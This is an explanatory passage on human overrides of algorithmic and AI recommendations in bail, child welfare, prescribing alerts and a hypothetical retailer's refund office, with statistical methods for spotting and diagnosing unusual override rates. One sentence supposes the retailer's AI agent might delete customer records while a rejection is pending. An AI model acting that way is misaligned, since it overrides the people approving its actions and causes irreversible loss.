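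This is good evidence that frequent overriding was associated with worse results in these companies, but it has limits. Nobody assigned managers to applicants at random. The jobs were simple and people did them alone, so an interviewer's impression probably mattered less than it would for a nurse or an engineer. The managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from a bad exception.

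### The outcome nobody sees

The later hires let Hoffman and colleagues see some of the outcomes that records usually leave out. Bail records have the same gap that the researchers in Wisconsin faced. They show a judge's mistake in releasing someone who then disappears, but not in detaining someone who would have come back.

Missing outcomes can make it impossible to tell whether people who override do better or worse than the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based algorithm predicted each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.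 The records can't show whether detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 98%, a range found by assuming first that none of those defendants would have, and then that all of them would have.

### How random assignment helps

The court's rota allows a much better estimate. Judges worked in shifts, and defendants went before whichever judge was on duty. Judges who covered the same kinds of shift should therefore have seen similar defendants, so differences in their results should come from their own decisions. The method has four steps.

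1. For each judge, find the share of defendants released and the share of those who then committed misconduct.
2. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. If one judge releases 80% of defendants and 12% of them commit misconduct, and another releases 90% and the figure is 13%, the line reaches 14% at 100%. That estimates how all the defendants would have behaved, including those whom both judges detained.
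3. Repeat this for only the defendants below a given risk score. The result estimates how much misconduct there would be if the algorithm released everyone up to that score.
4. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

The last step separates skill from strictness. Suppose a judge thinks the algorithm is too lenient and detains more people than it recommends, but ranks defendants in the same order. That judge overrides often, yet the defendants' misconduct rate is the same as it would be if the algorithm detained that many people. A judge can do better or worse than the algorithm at the same strictness only by ranking defendants differently.

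One of the method's three main assumptions is that judges received similar defendants. Their caseloads matched on everything the researchers could check, but an unrecorded difference could remain. Another is that the line continues in the same direction up to 100%. This is fairly safe here because many judges released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups, and a more cautious calculation changed the main result very little.

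The third assumption is that the outcome measures what the judges were supposed to achieve. In this city, the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, but many approvers have broader duties. If the retailer's administrator rejects a deletion because another team needs the records for an audit, a study that counted only database errors would score the rejection as a mistake.

### Bail judges who beat the algorithm

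By this method, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates.

About 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random. The totals support this. An estimated 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges actually released, so the judges seem to have detained some of the safer defendants. Since they released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those detained would have committed misconduct. That number is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would shift it by about six points.

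The judges who were better at overriding the algorithm and those who were worse did so at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. A court that investigated the judges with the highest override rates would therefore have learned almost nothing about who was overriding well. The differences in skill were real, though, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

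The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which is a strong predictor of risk. They were also more likely to release people despite warnings from court staff, such as that the person might harm someone, even though these warnings predicted misconduct.

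The weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. Their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a very serious crime, such as a killing, while on release. The stronger judges' rate barely moved after such cases. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

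These findings about information are less certain than the 90% figure. The estimates for individual judges are noisy, so the researchers had to group judges by probable skill. A court could not safely use these estimates to decide which judges to trust.

### Child-welfare staff who received wrong scores

Bail judges were overriding an algorithm that worked as intended, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what people do when the tool is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline whose staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool scored most reports from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would go into care was high enough, the screen marked an investigation as mandatory, though staff could decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

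The fault sometimes fed the tool zeros in place of a family's real history. The researchers later recalculated the scores, which let them compare the scores staff had seen with the correct ones. Their analysis covered 11,802 reports and left out those that the law required staff to investigate.

Staff investigated 66% of the reports marked mandatory and overrode the mark on the other 34%. They overrode it on 43% of the reports marked mandatory by mistake. The difference is modest, but many of the errors were small. Some of these reports might have had a true score just below the threshold, and investigating them may well have been right.

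Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and offered services in more than half of the cases where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the hotline staff's choices, although nobody visited the families they decided not to investigate.

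The staff probably didn't notice a fault, but they could judge the risk for themselves because they could listen to the call and open the family's original records, and they had done the job without a score before. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff trained only with the tool would do as well. An approver needs similar access to the original information to catch an agent's errors. The retailer's administrator can catch a faulty list of duplicates by looking in the database, but not by reading the agent's summary of it.

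The correct score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a decision was right. The study also lacks random assignment, since the fault could distort scores most for families with long histories. The study is still strong evidence against making such scores binding. If staff had been unable to override, every score wrongly above or below the threshold would have led to a wrong decision.

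### Medical alerts

Override rates that would alarm a court are normal in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations, and doses too high for a patient's kidneys. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with average override rates from 46% to 96%.

In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors read the patients' records and judged whether each override was appropriate. This partly avoids the problem of unseen outcomes, because reviewers can assess the decision on the evidence without waiting for someone to be harmed. But the results depend on the reviewers' criteria as well as on the prescribers. Across studies, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. All five studies that looked for harm linked inappropriate overrides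 to more harmful drug reactions.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) compared the 25 prescribers who most often overrode kidney alerts with the other 15 in its sample. All 40 had each received more than 20 of these alerts at practices linked to two Boston hospitals. The reviewers didn't know any prescriber's override rate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides at the same practices by the 62 prescribers who most often dismissed warnings about drug combinations. EHRIntelligence, a trade news site, reported on later kidney alerts for inpatients at one of the two hospitals, Brigham and Women's.

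| Who overrode | Type of alert | Years | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 most frequent overriders (Cho and colleagues) | Kidney | 2009–2011 | 95.0% | 28.4% |
| The other 15 prescribers (Cho and colleagues) | Kidney | 2009–2011 | 78.9% | 31.6% |
| 62 most frequent overriders (Slight and colleagues) | Drug combination | 2009–2011 | 60.2% among all prescribers | 68.2% |
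| All prescribers for inpatients (EHRIntelligence) | Kidney, change of dose | 2017–2018 | 100% | 90.5% |

The first two rows show that frequent overriders made more inappropriate overrides than the others, although each override was about equally likely to be appropriate in both groups. Out of every 100 alerts, the frequent overriders made about 27 appropriate overrides and 68 inappropriate ones, while the others made about 25 and 54. Only about two of the 16 extra overrides were appropriate. The reviewers read just 289 charts, and the two groups may have had different patients, so the exact split is uncertain.

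Whether an override is right seems to depend more on the type of alert than on the person. Frequent overriders were usually wrong about kidney alerts and usually right about drug combination alerts, although the two studies used different criteria. Prescribers at Brigham and Women's overrode every alert and were mostly right, because only 12.5% of the alerts to change a dose were appropriate.

An appropriate override can also become unsafe later. In 121 of the appropriate overrides that Slight and colleagues reviewed, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, but the records showed monitoring in only 43.

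### Good judgement or habit

When people override almost everything, you can't tell from their records whether they are thinking. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama in 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. Many of the alerts were plainly poor. The patient had already received the drug in 70% of cases, and the drug exactly matched the recorded allergy in only about 10%.

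However, a careful prescriber would override alerts far more often when the patient had taken the drug before. Prescribers at this hospital overrode 98.9% of those alerts and 98.8% of the rest. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions. Doctors there told the researchers that they often expected a false alarm and picked a meaningless reason to dismiss it. The most likely explanation combines both causes, in that the software produced so many false alarms that doctors stopped reading the alerts, including the valid ones.

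Doctors in another study were much more selective. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but 4% of the rest. The overall override rate was 37%, ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, where patients often depend on these drugs. A doctor who overrode half of the alerts would therefore stand out in emergency care but not in rheumatology.

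The design of an alert can matter more than the doctor's specialty. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a hospital's software stopped 97% of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54% of those with a warning and 1% of those with a reminder. The levels covered different problems, so design doesn't explain the whole difference. But a manager who compared doctors' override rates without checking which level of alert each doctor received would mostly measure the effect of the software's settings.

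Some alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. The clinician could do nothing useful except dismiss it.

### What best explains frequent overriding

Frequent overriding has worked well when people had relevant information that the tool lacked and used it selectively. This fits the hotline staff, the best bail judges, and the car parts merchants who knew more than their tool about new products. Extra information isn't enough, since the weaker judges had it too and it made their decisions worse.

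In hiring and bail, where the tools were reasonably accurate, errors of judgement by the people overriding them explain most of the poor results. The records rarely show whether these errors are biases or honest mistakes. A manager who favours applicants who share their hobbies and one who overrates their own skill at interviewing could leave the same pattern of overrides. The remedies differ, because feedback might help the second manager but not the first.

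Incentives can change how often people override without making them better at it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a mistake if the algorithm made it too. A low override rate may therefore reflect a wish to avoid blame as much as agreement with the algorithm.

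When nearly all approvers override nearly everything, the best explanation is a fault in the system. Dozens of prescribers using the same software are unlikely to share the same bad judgement. A high rate from one person is harder to interpret. The administrator's 82% is closer to the rates for medical alerts than to the bail judges' 18%, which is a reason to check the agent's proposals and instructions early. If other approvers reject only 10% of similar proposals, the administrator is more likely to be the cause.

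None of these records comes from a language model or an agent. A bail algorithm makes one recommendation per case, but an agent whose request is rejected may revise its plan and ask again, so a single disagreement can produce several rejections. If the retailer's agent proposed each deletion four times in slightly different forms, the administrator's 41 rejections could come from about ten decisions. Anthropic's approval rates for Claude Code do describe a current agent, but they don't show what would have happened if users had approved the requests they rejected.

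## How to detect an override pattern and find its cause

Suppose the retailer also has 40 staff who review an AI system's recommendations to pay or refuse refund claims, and who make the final decision on each claim. Across the office, reviewers override 8% of the recommendations, but one overrides 15%. Before blaming that reviewer, the retailer has to rule out chance and a harder set of claims as explanations for the difference, and then find out whether the overrides were mistakes.

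### What to log

*Human review*, part of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audit toolkit, recommends that organisations log each override and the reason for it. The retailer should log acceptances too, because without them it can't calculate an override rate or see who accepts bad recommendations.

| Field | What to record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The exact proposal, with a shared ID for repeated versions | One disagreement that the log counts several times |
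| System version | The model, its instructions and the rules in force | A rise after an update |
| Final decision | Accepted, changed, rejected, escalated or expired | Overrides under another name |
| Direction | Whether the reviewer paid or refused against the system's advice | Opposite habits that cancel out in a total |
| Reason | A short menu and a box for comments | Missing information and software faults |
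| Reviewer | The person and their role | Individual patterns |
| Time taken | From opening the case to deciding | Rubber-stamping |
| Case features | Type, value and, where the law allows, the affected person's group | Case mix and bias |
| Later outcome | Complaints, appeals and any fraud | Whether the decision was right, if anyone can tell |

The log's decision field needs more than two options. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), air traffic controllers can accept a recommendation, override it, modify it, ask someone such as the pilot to verify it, temporarily switch off part of the system, or refer the problem to technical staff. The log should also record incentives. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose recording how a clinic is paid, because payment per visit rewards a doctor for referring a patient to a specialist instead of starting the treatment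 the AI recommends.

The reason for an override is the hardest field to collect. At the two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff gave no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the override. They rarely typed comments, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC".

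A good menu of override reasons can show that many overrides aren't disagreements. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients, which users overrode 742 times. In 650 cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Most of the overrides postponed the decision, but a simple count would treat all 742 as rejections of the advice.

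### Is 15% unusually high?

The reviewer has overridden 30 of 200 recommendations, and the office rate would predict 16. The *standard error* measures how far a rate typically strays from its true value by chance. For a true rate p and n cases, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.08 × 0.92/200) = 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The gap of 7 points is about 3.6 standard errors. If the reviewer's true rate were 8%, a set of 200 cases would contain 30 or more overrides only about once in 1,500 times.

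With 20 cases, the same 15% would mean little, because it would be only three overrides. The standard error would be 6.1 points, and about one in five reviewers with a true rate of 8% would override three or more times by chance.

The retailer is also comparing 40 people at once. If it flags anyone more than two standard errors above the office rate, each ordinary reviewer has a 2.3% chance of being flagged, so checking all 40 will produce about one false flag. Repeating the check every month on new cases would produce about 11 a year.

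Hospitals have the same problem when they compare surgeons' death rates. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) describes two common limits. An *alert*, at about two standard errors, is a reason to raise the result with the person concerned. An *alarm*, at about 3.1, may lead to a formal review. Each time 40 ordinary reviewers are checked against the alarm limit, there is about a 1 in 25 chance of a false high result. The refund reviewer's result is above both limits.

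This calculation assumes the decisions are independent. If 20 of the 30 overrides came from one faulty instruction, the retailer has found one problem that occurred 20 times. It should read the reasons for the overrides before it relies on the 3.6.

### Adjusting for case mix

Suppose the office overrides 5% of recommendations on routine claims and 20% on claims without a receipt. Routine claims make up 80% of the total, which gives the overall 8%. But this reviewer handled 100 claims of each kind. At the office's rates, anyone with that workload would make 5 + 20 = 25 overrides. The adjusted rate is

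(observed overrides / expected overrides) × office rate = (30/25) × 8% = 9.6%.

The reviewer's override count is now only 1.1 standard errors above the expected number, so the retailer has no reason to single out the reviewer. If the reviewer had handled the usual mix of cases, the expected number would have been 16 and the count would still be alarming.

The expected number shows what colleagues would have done, which may not be right. If the rest of the office accepts bad recommendations, a careful reviewer will look abnormal after any adjustment. The choice of case features can also hide bias. If the whole office is too harsh on customers from poor districts and the retailer adjusts for district, the harsh decisions become "expected" and the bias disappears from the figures.

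No adjustment captures every difference between cases, so reviewers' rates usually vary more than chance would predict. Statisticians call this *overdispersion*. In Pavlou and colleagues' data on heart surgery at 41 hospitals, the variance was 4.39 times what chance would produce, even after they adjusted for patients' risk. When they widened the limits to allow for this, only two hospitals stood out, one for doing better than expected. If the refund office had the same overdispersion, the gap of 3.6 standard errors would shrink to 1.7, below even the alert limit.

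The retailer should therefore estimate its own correction from its 40 reviewers. But the correction treats the existing spread among reviewers as normal, so a few extreme reviewers can widen the limits enough to fall within them.

### Funnel plots and running charts

A *funnel plot* shows every reviewer on one chart. *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* lists its four parts. For the refund office, these would be the override rate on the vertical axis, the number of cases on the horizontal axis, a horizontal line at the 8% target, and the limits. The limits form a funnel because they narrow as the number of cases grows.

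| Cases reviewed | Alert above | Alarm above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.9% | 26.7% |
| 50 | 15.5% | 19.9% |
| 200 | 11.8% | 13.9% |
| 800 | 9.9% | 11.0% |

These figures come from the standard error formula without correction and are rough for small numbers of cases. A 15% rate is unremarkable at 50 cases but alarming at 200.

A reviewer inside the limits may still differ from colleagues. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, studied 88 Dutch intensive care units over 11 years and found real differences even among results inside the narrowest limits. For similar patients in two randomly chosen units, the odds of dying were typically about 13% higher in the worse one. Some units stayed on the high side of the funnel year after year, and the researchers recommend looking at trends as well as each year's plot.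 A refund reviewer who was 1.5 standard errors above the office rate in each of six quarters would never trigger an alert, but the six results combined would be about 3.7 standard errors above it.

Running charts update after every case, so they can catch a change before the quarter ends. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) combines two kinds of running chart for surgeons. The simpler one keeps a running total of observed minus expected events. For the refund reviewer, each override would add 0.92 and each acceptance would subtract 0.08. The total after 200 cases is +14, which is easy to read as 14 more overrides than expected. But a long run of low rates can hide a later rise, because the total has to climb back from well below zero.

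A *CUSUM* chart, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + W).

For detecting a doubling of the override rate from 8% to 16%, W is ln(0.16/0.08) = 0.69 for an override and ln(0.84/0.92) = −0.09 for an acceptance. The chart signals when the score passes a limit. A limit of 4 would detect the doubled rate after about 95 cases on average and give a false alarm about once in 2,500 cases. A limit of 3 would detect it after about 65 cases but give a false alarm about once in 900.

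Cordier and colleagues also mark the period between the last zero and the signal. For the retailer, that period would show roughly when the change began, and staff could compare it with the dates of software updates and new policies.

Running charts also need case-mix adjustment, which means replacing the 8% with each claim's expected override rate. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, Wittenberg (2022) found that a changing mix of patients considerably affects false alarms, which become more common as the average risk falls. If the retailer starts approving difficult claims by another route, it should recalculate the limit for the remaining claims.

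No standard specifies which limits the retailer should use. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a review of research, and found that organisations still struggle to set baselines and thresholds for monitoring AI systems after release. It also found that the interaction between people and AI is understudied, and that organisations underuse the data their systems already record. The retailer should at least choose its limits before it sees whom they flag.

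### From pattern to cause

| Pattern | Likeliest explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer is high | The reviewer or their cases | Case mix, then a blind second review |
| Everyone rises after an update | The system | Both versions on the same past cases |
| Everyone rises without an update | New rules or circumstances | Interviews, and differences between sites |
| One type of recommendation is high | The system or its instructions | What reviewers choose instead |
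| One group of people is high | Bias in the reviewers or the system | Each reviewer's rates, then a review that hides the group |

When every approver's override rate rises at the same time, a recent update is an obvious possible cause. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that software upgrades, changed codes and edited rules commonly cause faults in medical alerts, and that the faults often last a long time. An alert that fails to appear is especially hard to notice. The override log won't show a missing recommendation either, because nobody can override a recommendation that the system never made.

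Overrides can also rise for reasons outside the software, which interviews with staff can reveal. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert at the Mayo Clinic that warned staff when a patient wasn't under the right infection precautions. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no errors in the alert's logic or changes to it. Interviews showed that the clinic had ended universal masking at about that time, and that nurses at the site considered the alert a job for infection control staff. The investigators recommended sending the alert silently to infection control staff instead.

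Sorting overrides by type of recommendation before sorting them by person is often useful. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 alerts produced nearly half of the overrides. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends also recording what experts choose instead. If the refund system keeps recommending full refunds on opened software and reviewers keep offering store credit, the retailer probably has a policy that nobody gave the system. The paper treats a high override rate in one category as a sign that the system doesn't match expert judgement. That is reasonable, but the experts could be wrong.

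Singh and colleagues list five causes of overrides: the clinician knows something the system doesn't, draws a different conclusion from the same facts, lacks the time or tools to follow the advice, follows a local protocol, or lacks the skill to carry out the advice. In their example of a skill gap, 35 of 50 doctors override a recommendation to start a heart drug because they aren't confident in prescribing it. These doctors need training, but a system that simply learned from their overrides would stop recommending a good treatment. The cause can't be identified from a single override, and Singh and colleagues haven't yet reported tests of their method for inferring it.

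Bias is harder to locate. Suppose the system approves claims from customers in poor districts and reviewers refuse 12% of them, compared with 6% of approved claims from elsewhere. With 500 approved claims in each group, the gap is 3.3 standard errors. If a few reviewers account for the gap, they are the likely source. If nearly all reviewers show it, they may share a prejudice, or the system may be too generous to claims from poor districts for some technical reason. The retailer can remove names and addresses from a sample of the claims and give it to new reviewers. If the gap disappears, the customers' identities probably influenced the first decisions. If it remains, the retailer should look for a difference in the claims themselves.

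### Irritated comments

People who override a faulty system sometimes type what is wrong with it, even if nobody reads the comments. In *Cranky comments* (2018), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues tested whether they could use such comments to find broken medical alerts at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. They read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 alert rules that had at least 10, and checked the complaints against patients' records and the rules' logic.

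The researchers classified 62 rules as broken, meaning the alert had appeared at least once when, by its own logic, it shouldn't have. Another 13 left out something important, and 45 were fine. The faulty rules made up 27% of the hospitals' active rules. That is a minimum, because the researchers didn't check rules with few comments.

They then tried three ways of ranking the rules so that staff could investigate the worst first.

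| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 |
|---|---|
| How often users left a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments with irritated words or punctuation | 16 |
| A simple machine-learning classifier trained on labelled comments | 17 |

Ranking the rules by number of comments did worse than chance, since a random ranking would have put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20. The tone of the comments was much more informative. One doctor wrote "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" after an alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to a patient who was already taking one. The rule had left out the drug class that includes carvedilol. Another alert, for low potassium, also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. Fixing the rule cut that alert from 977 appearances a week to 474.

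The researchers refined the list of words that signal irritation using the hospitals' own comments, so it may work less well elsewhere. People also get angry at correct advice, so an irritated comment is a reason to check a case but doesn't by itself show that the system is wrong. Checking takes little effort, and the hospital group now emails all the previous day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts, with the irritated ones highlighted.

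Larger organisations may have too many comments to read. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to summarise such comments. The retailer could do the same, but it should keep the originals, because a summary could omit the one detail that identifies the fault, such as a drug's name.

### Blind second review

Statistics can show that a reviewer is unusual, but someone has to read the cases to find out whether the reviewer is wrong. That person shouldn't know what the reviewer decided. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), a crime laboratory, introduced this rule for second examiners of firearms evidence.

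The refund office could mix 30 of the reviewer's overrides with 30 of their acceptances and give all 60 to each of two experienced colleagues. The colleagues should see the claim and the evidence, but not the system's recommendation, the reviewer's decision or the reviewer's name. If each claim takes five minutes, the exercise takes each colleague five hours.

If the two colleagues agree with 26 of the 30 overrides, the system or its instructions probably need fixing, and the rest of the office may be overriding too little. If they agree with only six, the reviewer is probably at fault. If they often disagree with each other, the policy may be too vague to apply consistently. Their review of the recommendations the reviewer accepted shows whether the reviewer is also missing bad ones.

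After the colleagues have recorded their answers, they should read the reviewer's reasons and say whether they would change their answers, because the reviewer may have phoned the customer and learned something that isn't in the file. Even then, agreement doesn't prove a decision was correct, since colleagues who learned the same outdated policy will make the same mistake. But agreement gives the retailer something to judge by when the log can't show how the rejected option would have turned out.

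### Planted test cases

The Houston laboratory also slips made-up samples into its normal work, and by December 2015 analysts in three of its nine disciplines couldn't tell whether they were handling a real case or a test. Between 2015 and 2018 its analysts completed 901 planted cases and recognised 51 of them as tests.

The refund office could plant claims that the system recommends paying despite a forged receipt. It should also plant claims with sound recommendations, which are a more useful test of someone with a high override rate. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past near misses, after a team with plenty of time has worked out the right answer. The software must block payment on every planted claim.

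Testing one person this way takes a long time. If 1 case in 50 is a test, someone who reviews 200 claims a month sees four tests. After ten tests with eight correct answers, the reviewer's true success rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. At the same success rate, 100 tests would narrow that range to between 71% and 87%, but they would take about two years. The whole office, however, completes 160 tests a month, enough to show quickly whether reviewers as a group are missing errors.

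The tests also take staff time, because someone outside the review team has to invent realistic cases and keep them secret. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* identifies the lack of a dedicated quality division as an obstacle to copying Houston's programme. Stout's slides in *The Recovery of Houston* quote a complaint that the laboratory's focus on quality control was "just slowing things down". One test in 50 adds only about 2% to the reviewing work, but staff in an office with a long queue will notice the extra work.

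### Low rates and gaming

A low override rate needs the same scrutiny. Singh and colleagues argue that when a clinician accepts 95% of recommendations, her agreement is almost uninformative, because she accepts most of them without evaluating them. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each request and how many they approve per hour. If a reviewer accepts 200 refund recommendations at six seconds each, and reading a claim takes at least a minute, the reviewer can't be reading them. A longer time is weaker evidence that the reviewer did read the claim, since it may have been open on the screen while the reviewer did something else.

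An overall override rate can also hide a rate of zero on the decisions that do the most harm. The ICO describes recruitment in which a manager weighs a successful candidate's whole profile but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. In the refund office, an 8% rate could consist of 16% on recommendations to pay and zero on recommendations to refuse. Customers whose valid claims the AI recommended refusing would then get no real review.

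Once reviewers know that managers watch the override rate, they can change it without improving their decisions. They can lower it by recording rejections as "changes", passing difficult claims to colleagues or letting those claims expire, and raise it by rejecting a few trivial recommendations each week. A target range, such as 5% to 12%, would encourage both. The retailer should count changes, escalations and expired requests alongside overrides, assign claims at random within each type, and give more weight to planted cases and blind reviews than to the rate.

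Planted cases don't fully solve the problem, because a reviewer can avoid mistakes by not deciding. Houston's firearms examiners made no outright errors in 51 planted cases, but they answered "inconclusive" in 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. That caution may have been justified where the evidence was poor. But an office that counted only wrong answers would give a perfect score to a reviewer who escalated every difficult claim.

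If the developers' contract rewards a low override rate, they can also lower the rate without improving the system's decisions. They can make the system recommend whatever reviewers usually accept, even when the reviewers are wrong, or send difficult claims to people without a recommendation. The retailer should therefore check whether the system still makes recommendations on difficult claims before treating a falling override rate as progress.

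## What organisations do about repeated overrides

Once a blind second review has shown whether a reviewer's overrides were right, the organisation can respond, from mildest to most severe, by asking for a reason for each override, requiring a second signature, setting an expected range for overrides, coaching the reviewer, suspending the reviewer's power to override, or correcting or withdrawing the AI system. US juvenile detention centres and banks have long experience with most of these responses, though with scoring tools far simpler than today's AI.

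### Asking for a reason

When police arrest a minor in the US, staff at many detention centres add up points for the offence and the young person's record. If the score is above a cutoff, the recommendation is to lock the minor up before the court hearing; otherwise it is release or an alternative such as home detention. Staff can override the recommendation. *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (Steinhart, 2006), a guide for the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a charity that funds detention reform, recommends that staff record the reason for any override on the scoring form.

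Reasons for overrides have to be specific to be useful. Steinhart would replace "danger to others" with "minor threatens to harm others if released", which a supervisor can check. He also suggests separate boxes for parents whom staff can't find, parents who can't come yet and parents who refuse to take the child. More phone calls might solve the first problem, but if the parents refuse, the child needs somewhere else to stay.

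If a list of override reasons includes a vague option, people may choose it for most overrides. In figures for 2013–14 from Voices for Children, an advocacy group in Nebraska, officers chose "other" for 65.8% of the young people they detained against the tool's advice, most often because they worried that the child would run away. Tools of the kind Steinhart describes already score the risk of missing court, so many of these officers were probably disagreeing with the tool about that risk rather than adding something it had left out. A form from the Maryland Department of Juvenile Services requires an explanation with "other" and lists practical obstacles, such as a full shelter, separately from the officer's own judgement.

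Banks sort overrides of credit scores in a similar way. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), part of a US bank supervisor's manual whose text dates from 2007, describes three types:

- An *informational* override uses facts that the score doesn't include.
- A *policy* override follows a special rule that management has set for some applications.
- An *intuitional* override rests on the lender's own judgement.

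The retailer could use the same types to classify overrides in its refund office, because each type needs a different remedy. It could give the system the missing facts, write the special rule into the system's instructions, or test whether the reviewer's judgement is sound.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal departments use to make or support decisions about people. Departments must complete an impact assessment, which includes questions on whether a human can override the system and whether the department will log overrides. Answering yes earns points for reducing risk. A department with at least 80% of the available points can subtract 15% from its raw impact score, which may put the system in a lower category with lighter duties. But a department can earn the points for a log without committing to act on what the log shows, and neither the directive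 nor the assessment sets a maximum override rate.

### A second signature

Steinhart also recommends that a supervisor sign each override, as does a juvenile court checklist from the NCJFCJ (2021), a US judges' organisation. Maricopa County, Arizona, adopted this rule on 28 April 2008. Officers who wanted to detain someone who scored below the cutoff had to call the supervisor on duty and explain why.

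Rodriguez and Eells (2013), in *An Impact Evaluation of Three Strategies Created to Reduce Disproportionate Minority Contact*, concluded that the rule had affected how many young people the county detained, but most staff they interviewed thought it made little difference. The county detained about 35% of low-scoring young people each year after the change, and 43% in 2012. These detentions had already been falling since 2001, and the study had no comparison county, so it can't show what would have happened without the rule.

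The county also changed the tool in September 2010, so that it no longer counted factors such as gang affiliation and a perceived threat to a particular person. An officer who kept detaining people for those reasons would now be overriding the score, even though the officer's judgement hadn't changed.

Staff told the researchers that overrides were rare, but the rate was 35%. One estimated that supervisors agreed with officers 95% of the time. If that is right and every such detention needed a supervisor's approval, officers asked to detain about 37 of every 100 low-scoring young people, and supervisors refused about two of those requests. The rule may also have discouraged officers from making weak requests, an effect the 95% estimate doesn't measure. Supervisors heard the officer's case for detention before deciding, so they were less independent than a colleague who reads the file without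 knowing the first decision.

Whether overriding an AI agent should require a second signature depends on the direction of the override. The retailer's senior administrator should never need one to reject the deletion of customer records, because the agent might delete them while the request is pending. The rejection should take effect at once, and a colleague can review it later. A second signature makes more sense when a reviewer wants to go further than the system recommends, for example by paying a large refund that the system would refuse.

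### Expected ranges

Juvenile detention has the clearest numerical limits on overrides. Steinhart reports that the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a research organisation, proposed that staff detain no more than 15% of the young people whose scores qualify them for release or an alternative. Advisers to the Casey Foundation's programme generally suggested a maximum of 15–20%, though the foundation imposed no rigid limit. In Steinhart's view, a rate above 25% means the screening system needs immediate repairs.

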